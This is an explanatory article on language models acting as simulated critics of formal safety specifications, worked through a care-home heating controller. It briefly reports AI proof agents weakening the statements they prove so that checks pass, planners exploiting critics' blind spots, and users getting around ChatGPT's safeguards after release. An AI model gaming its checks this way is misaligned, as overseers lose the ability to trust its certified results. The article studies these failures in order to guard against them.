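# Language models as simulated human critics of safety specifications

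## Safety specifications, their holes and the idea of a simulated critic

A formal specification states mathematically which behaviours or outcomes of a system are acceptable. Engineers write one so that a computer can check that a design meets requirements such as a train door never opening between stations or a pump never exceeding a set dose. No author foresees every case, so a system can satisfy every clause and still produce an outcome that the specification's authors, or the people who live with the system, would reject at once. One proposed remedy is a simulated critic, a language model that engineers ask to predict whether people would object to a described outcome, and why, so that the specification can be repaired before anyone builds or deploys the system.

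The proposal developed alongside a branch of AI safety research that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names three components that such a guarantee needs: a specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Without it, engineers can verify how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, but not how those outputs affect people. The verifier is a program that uses the world model to check the system against its specification. It produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in every case or only an upper limit on the probability of failure.

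### What a proof covers

Take a heating controller for a care home. Its authors adopt one rule: whenever a room is occupied, its temperature is between 18 and 24 °C. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time, the rule reads

G(occupied → 18 ≤ T ≤ 24)

where T is the temperature of the room. G means "always". Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains the equivalent operator in TLA+, a language for specifying software: "always P" is true if P is true now and in every future state. The arrow means "if ... then", and logicians count an "if ... then" statement as true whenever its first half is false. To the temperature rule the authors add an energy cap, a fixed amount that the building may use each day.

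The world model for this home would contain equations for heat loss through the walls, the boiler's output, a range of weather, and assumptions about when residents enter and leave rooms. The verifier takes the controller, the world model and the rule, and tries to prove that no course of events that the world model allows breaks the rule.

Even if it succeeds, the guarantee still depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this by assuming that the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step. A proof over n steps then justifies a belief of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will comply. With hourly steps over a year, n is 8,760, and this lower bound is about 99.1 per cent if ε is one in a million, or about 42 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand.

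Even when ε is zero, the proof covers only the rule. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from the verification firm Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that a machine-checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. No proof checker can settle whether the model matches the real system, or whether the specification matches what people want. The care home's proof does not protect residents from damp, noise or stale air, because the rule mentions none of them.

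### Holes as a difference between two sets

An outcome, for the care home, is a full history of the building over some period: the temperature of every room, who was where, what broke. Let S be the set of outcomes that satisfy the specification. Let I be the set of outcomes that fit the intent, meaning what the authors and the affected people would accept if they understood the outcome. A hole is an outcome, or a family of similar outcomes, that lies in S but outside I:

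holes = S \ I

The reverse difference, I \ S, contains acceptable outcomes that the specification forbids. This is over-strictness. The heating rule is over-strict for a resident who likes her room at 25 °C and for anyone who opens a window for ten minutes on a frosty morning. Engineers have a fair chance of noticing over-strictness, because the verifier rejects designs that looked good and somebody investigates. A hole gives no such signal, because the verifier passes it. Some authors therefore err towards over-strictness. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" specifications of this kind, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

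The same notation shows where a proof falls short. Let R be the set of outcomes that the controller can bring about according to the world model. The verifier proves that R lies inside S, but residents care whether R lies inside I. The first claim implies the second only if R contains no holes, that is, if R ∩ (S \ I) is empty. A hole that the current controller cannot reach does no damage for now, but it stays in the specification, and a more capable replacement may reach it.

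Software researchers draw the same distinction in other words. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes an "intent gap" between what a user means and what a program does. He calls a specification complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour and sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, so holes are failures of completeness and over-strictness is a failure of soundness. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that should return the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automated check then showed that returning an empty list always satisfies it. It should also have required that everything in both lists appear in the result.

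Real intent has a less definite boundary than the symbol I suggests. People disagree about which outcomes are acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is vague, so in borderline cases it is controversial whether anyone has been harmed. This hardly matters for many holes, because nearly everyone would reject the outcomes they allow.

### Three holes in the heating rule

Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. When it is 0 °C outside, a room at 18 °C loses six-sevenths as much heat as a room at 21 °C, and a room that has cooled to the outdoor temperature loses none. A controller can therefore meet a tight energy cap more easily by holding rooms at the bottom of the temperature band, and more easily still by not heating them, which the rule allows only in empty rooms.

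One resulting hole is that the controller can satisfy the rule by driving the resident out of the bedroom. It keeps the room at exactly 18 °C with the fans at full speed, the resident moves to the lounge, the sensor registers an empty room, and the heating goes off. The controller never breaks the rule. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, which means meeting an "if A then B" rule by making sure that A never happens. The rule applies again as soon as somebody walks in, so the trick works only where the world model predicts that the room will stay empty, but a room that is unpleasant enough will stay empty. A repair is awkward to write because the people who wrote the rule object to the reason for the resident's absence, and the formula has no term for reasons. They could require the same band in every bedroom, occupied or not, but then the home may exceed its energy cap.

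The rule also allows the temperature to swing between 18 and 24 °C every few minutes, because each reading is within the band and the rate of change has no limit. Frail residents would find the room unbearable. Radiators are too slow to cause such swings, but a powerful warm-air system might if the energy cap allowed it. A clause limiting how far T may move in any ten minutes would be an easy fix.

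The rule sets no minimum temperature for a vacant bedroom or a closed wing. During a cold spell, the pipes there freeze and burst, and water comes through the ceiling below. A clause such as G(T ≥ 5), applied to every room, would prevent this. The specification doesn't mention pipes, and the world model may not either. If the equations describe air temperature but not plumbing, the verifier cannot represent a burst pipe, so someone has to know that cold rooms have pipes in them.

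All three require only a design method that searches widely for easy ways to comply, not malice or great intelligence in the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general pattern through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A temperature band tracks comfort well in homes with ordinary thermostats, but less well once an optimiser has looked for every way to satisfy the band without providing comfort.

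### From predicted disapproval to a critic of specifications

A caretaker would object to all three outcomes as soon as they were described. The idea behind the simulated critic is that a language model could often predict these objections because it has learned from an enormous record of human reactions.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made an early case for such machines, which he called predictive models of human approval and disapproval. He took up a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI systems would learn patterns of approval "Not just by watching, but also by reading". Drexler suggested training material ranging from news, fiction and advice columns to court records and moral philosophy. He also suggested inviting the public to fool the model with difficult cases, so that developers could train it on its mistakes. He thought such models could substantially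 reduce the problem of perverse instantiation, in which a system fulfils a goal in a way its author would never have wanted. But he cautioned that criteria for approval might be fairly simple for a self-driving car and intractable for a task with broad effects on human affairs.

Drexler meant these models to assess the plans and actions of AI agents. Later, in 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues remarked in passing that progress in AI should make good specifications easier to create, since AI systems could suggest new ones, critique proposed ones, or generate cases in which two candidates give different verdicts. Galois, a research company that works on formal methods, described a related arrangement in *Generative AI for Specifications*. An AI assistant drafts candidate specifications, a second program checks them for consistency, and a human designer chooses between them or answers questions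 in plain language. Galois also wrote that engineers must be able to check, among other things, that a specification matches human intuitions.

By May 2026, a funded research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) included this aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Ammann calls for tools that help people audit specifications by raising edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A separate strand concerns whose wishes count, and the hope is for specifications close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection. The thesis leaves the auditing method open. A language model that predicts objections is one candidate, and it is relevant to both strands.

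In the care home, engineers would find an outcome that satisfies the rule and the cap, and describe it in ordinary words: over a cold week the heating in four vacant bedrooms stayed off, a pipe burst, and the dining-room ceiling came down. They would then ask the model whether residents, relatives or staff would object, and on what grounds. A candidate outcome is one that engineers have checked against the specification and put to the critic in this way. If the model predicts an objection and the specification's writers agree with it, they would add a clause and run the verifier again.

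### A critic is different from a specification

A more direct way to use a language model's sense of what people mind is to let the model decide what is acceptable while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues include this option on a scale from 0 to 7, which ranks kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies each level to the care home.

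| Level | What serves as the specification | Care-home version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The controller has no stated limits |
| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | Staff and relatives rate its behaviour |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | "Keep residents comfortable", with a language model deciding what that means |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The 18–24 °C rule and the energy cap |
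| 4 | A logical formula with neural networks standing for some human concepts | "Always comfortable", with a trained network that detects discomfort |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI synthesises and humans audit | AI-drafted clauses on heat, air and plumbing, each with a human review |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | A full formal definition of harm to a resident |
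| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Heating is one small case among all the others |

At Level 2, the language model's judgement is the specification. If the model wrongly approves of bedrooms that residents have abandoned, those bedrooms meet the specification, and a controller that searches for approved outcomes will tend to find such mistakes. Authors use a simulated critic earlier, while they are writing the specification. They consider the objections it predicts, then give the verifier a formula at Level 3 or above that contains no language model.

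That changes the consequences of an error. A false alarm, an objection that people would not in fact make, takes up some of a reviewer's time. A hole that the critic misses stays in the formula, and the verifier will then certify systems whose harmful behaviour the formula fails to rule out. It is also easy to slip from one use to the other. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that harm might be defined by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. A model that predicted those judgements would be part of the specification, where the optimiser could again exploit its mistakes.

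### Cheap proofs and the specifications they rest on

Specifications have always had holes, but the holes matter more in 2026 because proofs, which used to be scarce, have become easy to produce. Kleppmann (2025) forecast this change in *Prediction*, reasoning that a language model may produce nonsense when it attempts a proof, but a proof checker, a small program that is itself formally verified, rejects any invalid attempt and makes the model try again. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days, largely on its own.

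In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had taken experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 points of entry into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. The Russian technology site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the project converted the specifications automatically from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it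 fails.

"Does not crash" is a useful specification with a very large S. A library that returns the wrong date without crashing satisfies it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this type, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, meaning intent that no one has written down. It notes that these errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

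Fermat's theorem is an easier case in this respect because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians agree about what it means. Once the checker accepts the proof, there is little left to doubt. Few systems that people live with have such a short and agreed statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove a given property and now ask what they can prove about a given system. Ammann concludes that, in auditing, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search scales up.

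The assumptions also deserve attention, because a critic of specifications does not correct an inaccurate model of the system. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The models scored near 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the actual code.

AI now drafts specifications as well as proofs, which creates another source of holes. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent trained to make proofs succeed has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. They reproduce a case in which researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator's formal version declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds, and the proof checker accepts a proof of the false statement for the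 same reason that the heating rule holds in an empty room. To catch the fault, someone has to compare the formal statement with what its author meant, and Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority for that comparison.

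## How a simulated critic searches for holes, step by step

Even the care home's single rule allows more possible histories of the building than the rule's writers could read in a lifetime. A simulated critic lets them read a small selection. The search has seven steps and needs a formal specification, a world model and a list of the groups the system affects.

1. Generate a varied set of outcomes that the world model allows.
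2. Run a model checker or solver on each outcome, and discard any that breaks the specification.
3. Describe each remaining outcome in words that a layperson can judge.
4. Ask the critic who would object to it, how strongly and why.
5. Rank the predicted objections by strength, and group those that rest on the same grounds.
6. Ask people, starting with the highest-ranked group, whether they do object.
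7. Amend the specification to exclude the outcomes they reject, run the verifier again and return to step 1.

A model checker searches a system's possible histories for one that breaks a rule, and a solver looks for values that make a set of formulas true. Step 2 is usually quick because checking one finished history is much easier than proving something about all of them. Engineers stop when several rounds produce no new kind of objection or when the money runs out, but holes may remain in either case.

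People make the final judgment in step 6 because no program has access to the intent. According to *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), software can test whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula matches what its user meant.

### One pass through the heating rule

Suppose the care home has a powerful warm-air system and the world model covers one freezing week in one-minute steps. In step 1, a solver looks for histories that fit the world model and use little energy. Each new history must differ from earlier ones in a stated way, such as which rooms are empty or how fast temperatures change. In step 2, the solver discards any history that breaks the temperature rule or the energy cap. In one discarded history, a resident sits for an hour at 16 °C after a window blows open. She would certainly object, but this is not a hole because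 the specification already forbids it.

The critic scores each predicted objection from 0 to 10, and the engineers have chosen to flag scores of 5 and above. The results for five of the surviving candidate outcomes might look like this.

| Description (step 3) | Predicted objection (step 4) | People's answer (step 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The fan in one resident's bedroom ran at full speed all evening, with the room at 18 °C. At nine she moved to the lounge and slept in an armchair. Her bedroom heating stayed off until shortly before she came back. | 9: the resident and her family, because she lost her bed for the night | They object |
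| The lounge went from 18 to 24 °C and back every ten minutes, all afternoon. | 8: residents, because the changes are exhausting | They object |
| Four vacant bedrooms had no heating and fell to −3 °C for four nights. | 8: the caretaker, because pipes may freeze | He objects |
| The office stood at 12 °C over the weekend and was back at 18 °C before anyone arrived on Monday. | 5: the manager, because paper files may get damp | She does not object |
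| Every occupied room stayed between 20 and 22 °C. | 0 | Nobody asks them |

The office is a false alarm, and it takes a minute of the manager's time. A real search would also return many near-copies, such as the fan trick in six other bedrooms. Step 5 groups them so that the reviewers deal with the trick once.

In step 7 the authors write three clauses. The first requires every room to stay at or above 5 °C. The second forbids the temperature of an occupied room from changing by more than 1 °C in ten minutes. It exempts empty rooms because a bedroom at 5 °C would otherwise need more than two hours to reach 18 °C. The third requires each resident's own bedroom to stay between 18 and 24 °C from nine in the evening until eight in the morning, whether or not she is in it. Meeting the third clause takes energy, so the verifier may find that the present controller now exceeds the energy cap. The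 authors then have to raise the cap or look for a better design.

On the second pass, the critic finds that the bedroom clause only partly fixes the problem. The clause removes the saving from an empty bedroom but doesn't limit the fans, so the solver can still produce a history in which they run at full speed and the resident spends the night in the armchair. The authors need another clause, on draughts or noise, and the world model needs a variable for whichever they choose.

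### Where candidate outcomes come from

A search can start from the rules or from likely complaints. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, sells a tool that starts from the rules. It checks statements against company policies that customers have turned into formal logic. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* explains that the tool generates scenarios the rules permit and shows the ones most likely to be wrong first. In one example, a policy grants parental leave to full-time employees after twelve months, and the tool generates a scenario in which a full-time employee is eligible after three. If the rules allow that, a rule is missing or wrong. A human reviewer, rather than a simulated critic, gives each scenario a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

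In the other route, a language model reads the plain-language requirement and invents examples that the specification should reject. A solver then checks whether the specification accepts them. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with GPT-5 on 43 requirements for small systems such as a university course register. For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", GPT-5 wrote a case in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled in two courses. This case exposed a hole in one faulty specification, which required every student to be enrolled in something but also allowed non-students to enroll.

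When the prompt contained several worked examples, 247 of GPT-5's 258 test cases were valid. Without examples, only 118 were, mostly because GPT-5 got the syntax of the specification language wrong. Cunha and Macedo then ran the cases against thousands of distinct faulty specifications, most of them written by their students. An average of 38 per cent of the faulty specifications went undetected with one passing and one failing case per requirement, and 6.4 per cent with five of each. Even with five of each, the cases detected every faulty specification for only 5 of the 35 requirements in that test. Nearly all the cases that contradicted the reference answer should have failed, and most of these concerned a single ambiguous requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues", which the students had also often misread.

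A solver can find outcomes that nobody would have thought of, though most of them will be uninteresting. A language model searches for plausible problems but finds only those it can generate. The two methods are easy to combine because the outcomes from both go through the same check in step 2.

Both depend on what the world model can represent. If it gives the resident a fixed timetable that keeps her in her bedroom from nine until eight, she can't leave in any history, and the first outcome in the table never arises. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, which means specifying a range of things a person might do without predicting which one she will do. The length of a time step matters too. With one-hour steps, a lounge that goes from 18 to 24 °C and back every ten minutes would show the same temperature at every reading, so no one judging the record would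 see the swings.

### Putting an outcome into words

Recording one room's temperature every minute for a week produces 10,080 numbers. A description has to leave out almost all of them, so the person or program that writes it determines what the critic can react to.

Fixed rules are one way to write it. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) uses them to turn formal mathematics into ordinary mathematical prose, because a language model may hallucinate. For the care home, a rule might print "Bedroom 4: empty, below 10 °C, 23:40 to 06:15". The text is faithful but stiff, and it covers only the features that someone wrote a rule for. A language model would write a better paragraph and might mention the armchair, but it might also get a detail wrong, and its tone wouldn't reveal the error.

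A language model that explains a policy fluently may still misjudge what the policy allows. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked language models to explain 587 policies that govern who may read or change data in Amazon's cloud. The reasoning models gave highly consistent explanations, but when asked whether a policy would allow a particular request, they were right only 59 to 68 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50.

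Their remedy was a tool that computes exactly which requests a policy allows and uses a language model only to shorten the result. The tool divides the number of requests that the short and exact versions both cover by the number that either covers, and uses the exact version if the ratio is too low. In one case the model reduced an expression of more than 4,000 characters to two short patterns with no loss. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a way to check rules written in plain language by translating each rule into logic, back into words and into logic again, then testing whether the two formulas are equivalent. On a separate measure of how far the wording had drifted in meaning, rules that failed this test scored 1.4 to 2.5 times as high as rules that passed.

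Most published work of this kind translates rules rather than describing outcomes. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a method that turns a requirement into temporal logic, restates the formula in plain language and asks the user to accept or correct it. One user wanted a projector blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The restatement showed that the formula only required the blind to be closed at some point in those five minutes, and one correction fixed it. Experts audited 634 formulas accepted in this way and judged 629 correct. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) pairs written explanations with a program that draws a formula as a timeline, so that people without training in logic can inspect it.

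Restating a rule catches a formula that differs from the sentence its authors had in mind. It would not have helped with the heating rule, because a perfect restatement, "whenever a room is occupied, its temperature is between 18 and 24 °C", is what the authors meant to write. To notice the hole, they have to see a case the rule allows, such as an empty bedroom at −3 °C.

The figure matters in that description because many people would approve of the saving if they read only that four vacant bedrooms had no heating. A summary of the lounge, where the temperature swings, might give only the average of 21 °C. A perfect critic would correctly predict from that summary that nobody would object, and the hole would go unnoticed. Loaded wording causes the opposite error, because a description such as "the controller drove a resident from her bed" already contains the objection.

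Tests of the critic alone cannot detect such losses. If the generator produces at least one example from 70 per cent of the families of holes, and the descriptions keep the objectionable detail for 90 per cent of those, a perfect critic finds 63 per cent of all families. A critic that recognises four in five of the families that reach it finds about half. Engineers can estimate the combined loss by planting known holes in the specification before step 1 and counting how many appear in the output of step 6.

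### Whose reaction to predict, and how to ask

The simplest critic predicts how an average person would react. The model can instead answer as several personas in turn, such as an 85-year-old resident with poor circulation, a night nurse, a visiting daughter and the manager who pays the fuel bill. Ten personas need ten times as many predictions, or 100,000 for 10,000 candidates, but the engineers learn who would object as well as whether anyone would.

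The engineers also have to decide how to combine the answers. Say the home has 20 residents, and an outcome leaves the two at the windy end of the building cold all night. Those two would score their objection at 9, and the other 18 would score theirs at 1. The mean is 1.8, far below the threshold of 5. If the engineers instead average within each group and use the highest group average, the outcome scores 9 and is flagged.

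That choice brings more false alarms, because every extra group is another chance for the critic to be wrong. If each of ten groups had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on a harmless outcome, the critic would flag 40 per cent of harmless outcomes. Each group's rate would have to fall to about half a per cent to bring the total back to 5 per cent. Predictions from a single model are unlikely to be independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

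AWS's tool for checking text has several language models translate the text into logic, and it keeps a translation only if enough of them support it. It then gives the whole text the worst of the remaining results. A simulated critic could likewise ignore an objection that appears in only one of ten runs, then flag the specification based on the strongest objection left. When groups disagree about what is acceptable, Ammann treats how to combine their preferences as an open research question and mentions bargaining solutions as a candidate.

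The form of the question also matters. Scores on a rating scale are easy to rank, but they measure only what the scale names, so a question about comfort will not bring up frozen pipes. An open question ("Would anyone object to this, and why?") can bring them up, but somebody or something has to sort the replies, and the wording can bias them. "What is wrong with this?" presupposes an objection, so the model will produce one for almost any outcome. Asking the open question first and then requesting a score avoids most of these problems but makes the exchange longer.

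### What the reviewers receive

Suppose the procedure gives the critic 10,000 candidate outcomes, 100 of which are holes. The critic flags 80 per cent of the holes (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless outcomes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 flagged outcomes, 80 (13.9 per cent) are real holes, so reviewers will disagree with the critic on about six of every seven flags. This would happen even with a fairly accurate critic, because holes are rare. The critic still saves reviewers a lot of time. At two minutes per outcome, they need about 19 hours to check the flagged outcomes, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000.

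Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would reduce the number of flags to 179, of which 45 per cent would be real holes. Raising recall to 90 per cent instead would halve the number of missed holes and barely add to the reviewers' work, with 585 flags rather than 575. Reviewers deal with false alarms every day but never see the missed holes, so they may press for a higher threshold, which would increase the misses. A random spot check of 100 unflagged outcomes has only roughly a 19 per cent chance of including a hole, because only about one in 470 of those outcomes is a hole.

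The harm from the 20 missed holes depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the 100 holes form ten families of ten, where each family shares one underlying trick, such as emptying a bedroom by making it unpleasant. The critic might catch eight members of every family. Reviewers would then learn of all ten tricks, and a well-written clause against each would also exclude the missed members. Or the critic might catch every member of eight families and none of the other two. Recall would still be 80 per cent, but the specification would still allow two tricks, and either would be enough for an optimiser that searches for easy ways to comply.

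More candidates help only if the critic's misses are independent. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each outcome, it would miss all ten members of a family about once in ten million times. With a shared blind spot, it would miss the first ten examples of a trick and the next ten thousand as well. The number of examples in a family is also a poor measure of its importance, because it depends on how often the generator happened to produce the trick. Frozen pipes, for example, might account for one candidate in 10,000 and contribute 1 per cent to measured recall.

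### Repairing the specification

A predicted objection is most useful for repair when it comes with a reason. Ye and Yin tested something close to this in translation experiments where a language model stood in for the user and corrected faulty formulas. When they replaced its corrections with a bare message that the formula was wrong, one small model's final accuracy fell from 76 to 50 per cent, and the accuracy of the strongest model they tested this way fell from 99.5 to about 90 per cent. Concrete cases also help. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system for auditing medical device requirements, in which a specific counterexample from a solver was the best signal for correcting wrong answers about those requirements.

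In the AWS tool, a reviewer who rejects a scenario writes down why, and the software uses the explanation to propose rule changes that the reviewer can inspect before accepting. The software saves each approved scenario as a permanent test to check that the rules still allow it. These tests guard against rules that are too strict, which is a risk when authors keep adding clauses in response to complaints. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced that customers could automate more of this refinement, including by using tests they had written in natural language.

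Authors can also compare the old specification, S₁, with the amended one, S₂. A solver can search for outcomes that satisfy S₁ ∧ ¬S₂, which the amendment newly forbids, and for outcomes that satisfy S₂ ∧ ¬S₁, which it newly allows. For the bedroom clause, the first search returns the night in the armchair, as intended. It also returns a week when a resident was in hospital and her bedroom was cold. Nobody objects to that outcome, so the authors might add an exception for long absences.

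Vatsa and colleagues built this comparison into their tool for cloud policies, which produces a summary of the requests that one version of a policy allows and the other does not. On the hardest task in their user study, reviewers judged policy changes correctly 93 per cent of the time with these summaries and 39 per cent without them.

The same search can help authors choose between two rival drafts, a use that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed for AI systems. It uses reviewers' time efficiently because every outcome they see favors one draft over the other. However, it never reveals a hole that both drafts share. If neither draft of the heating rule mentions noise, comparing them will not turn up an outcome with a noisy bedroom, and only the general search from step 1 can find one.

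## The case for simulated critics and the case against them

Whether the general search is worth running depends on what authors can learn about their specification from a predicted objection or the lack of one. Supporters and opponents have mostly argued this question in related debates about models of human approval, language models that replace people in surveys and experiments, and guaranteed safe AI, which is Dalrymple and colleagues' name for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee.

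### The case for

Put together from those debates, the argument in favour has five premises.

1. People readily recognise a bad outcome when someone describes it, even if they could not have written a rule to exclude it.
2. Books, films, news and court records contain a vast range of human actions and of other people's opinions about them. A model trained on that record can predict much of the disapproval an outcome would meet.
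3. A model is cheap and tireless, so it can review far more outcomes than a panel could and can stand in for people nobody invited.
4. A false alarm costs reviewers only a little time.
5. Nobody has to trust the critic, because an objection changes the specification only after people have confirmed it.

Conclusion: a simulated critic will remove holes that would otherwise have stayed in the specification, at little cost and little risk.

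Recognizing a bad outcome is easier than writing a rule. Someone writing a rule must ensure that every outcome in S lies inside I, while a caretaker who reads about one burst pipe only has to see that this outcome lies outside I. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Stuart Russell gives the example of a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, so it cooks the cat. Few owners would think to forbid this, but any owner would see the problem without an explanation.

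In the same interview, Russell called books, films and the web an incredible resource for learning human values, since they show "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Drexler, who credited Russell with the idea, added that an imperfect model of approval should contain a more reliable model of concern. A system using such a model might be unable to predict whether people would approve of something, but it could predict that they would care, and ask them. A critic of specifications mostly needs to make that second kind of prediction. In the care home, it does not have to predict whether the manager minds an office at 12 °C, only that she might want a say.

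Simulated critics save a lot of labour. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 100,000 judgments in the ten-persona example would need about two years of full-time work. *Role Architectures*, a 2023 essay by Drexler that focuses on language models, makes the general point that cross-checks between AI systems take "GPU time rather than salaries". Researchers who use simulated respondents, or "silicon samples", hope for similar savings, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) mentions the prospect of large experiments without respondent fatigue. Some of the people whose reactions matter cannot attend a panel at all, such as the residents who will move in five years from now.

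Supporters can also quantify the claim that false alarms are cheap. A flag is worth reading if the chance that it marks a real hole, multiplied by the cost of the damage, exceeds the cost of reading it. If a two-minute review costs £1 and a burst pipe costs £10,000, any chance above one in 10,000 is enough. In the earlier example, about one flag in seven was real.

The closest published idea to the simulated critic is in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 draft by David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. Dalrymple, who later led the work on guaranteed safe AI, proposed "elicitors", AI services that help people express their wishes in a formal language. Some elicitors would look for courses of events that satisfy every wish stated so far but people would strongly disapprove of. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, compare this to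 red-teaming, which means attacking one's own design to find its weaknesses. Dalrymple has since said that his later thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme makes the draft largely outdated.

### Many critics and many plans

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* gives critics a wider job. Generative models propose many plans for a task, and people discard most of them with the help of diverse, independent critics. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor the results and guide revisions. The care home's manager might receive fifty heating plans, with one critic's comments on comfort and another's on damage to the building. The manager could then try the most promising plan in one wing for a week.

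Diversity matters because different critics are less likely to miss the same bad plans. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are bad and each critic misses a fifth of the bad ones. One critic lets 20 through. Three critics whose misses are independent let through fewer than one on average, but three that miss the same plans still let through 20. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning to redundant components. If two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n².

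Drexler's *Role Architectures* observes that similar roles may require only different prompts, which makes extra critics very easy to add. But critics that differ only in their prompts have learned from the same text, so it is hard to assume that they miss problems independently.

Choosing plans also demands more of the critics than searching a specification does. If AI planners compete for the critics' approval, the winning plans will tend to be those whose faults the critics overlook. A solver that generates candidate outcomes from a specification instead looks for outcomes that comply with the rules, whatever the critics think of them. A commenter on Drexler's post raised the related worry that a collection of mostly well-behaved systems can still face strong pressure in a bad direction, such as towards a larger budget.

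Drexler proposes limiting the damage that any of the remaining errors can do. He assumes that language models "usually do approximately what we want" but sometimes make serious mistakes. In his approach, people therefore make the choices, and no single proposal or evaluation has high stakes.

### The case against

Opponents can accept that people recognise bad outcomes and still reject the conclusion. Their argument also has five premises.

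1. Authors write rules against the complaints they know about. The holes that remain lie among unfamiliar outcomes, where the record of human reactions is thinnest.
2. A language model learns how people word their judgments, which is different from judging. Its success on familiar outcomes is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.
3. When a critic raises no objection, engineers become more confident whether or not the specification is any better.
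4. However many holes a critic finds, the number sets no upper limit on how many are left.
5. One remaining hole is enough to cause harm, because the verifier will certify a system that exploits it.

Conclusion: a simulated critic cannot show that a specification is safe, and it may persuade engineers that it is.

The claim about unfamiliar outcomes rests on a selection effect. Suppose 90 per cent of bad outcomes are familiar and 10 per cent are strange, and a specification's rules exclude 95 per cent of the familiar ones but only 20 per cent of the strange ones. Of every 1,000 bad outcomes, the rules miss 45 familiar and 80 strange ones, and these are the holes. A critic that recognises 90 per cent of familiar bad outcomes and 30 per cent of strange ones has a recall of 84 per cent on all bad outcomes but only 52 per cent on the holes. A test on everyday judgments would therefore overstate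 the critic's value, even if every answer were scored correctly.

One of the works cited in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) argues that language models that replace human participants can "misportray and flatten identity groups", which would be a serious fault in a critic meant to speak for a frail resident. More detailed personas may not fix this, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions fail to make a model faithful to individuals. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) report hints of bias and shallow judgment in one model, though they present their study as a case analysis rather than a verdict on the method.

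The faults that red-teaming finds do not show what faults remain. Dalrymple and colleagues give the best-known example. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in great detail over several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to argue against relying on red-teaming for AI systems. The argument applies equally to specifications, including those that guaranteed safe AI needs.

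### Disagreements about facts

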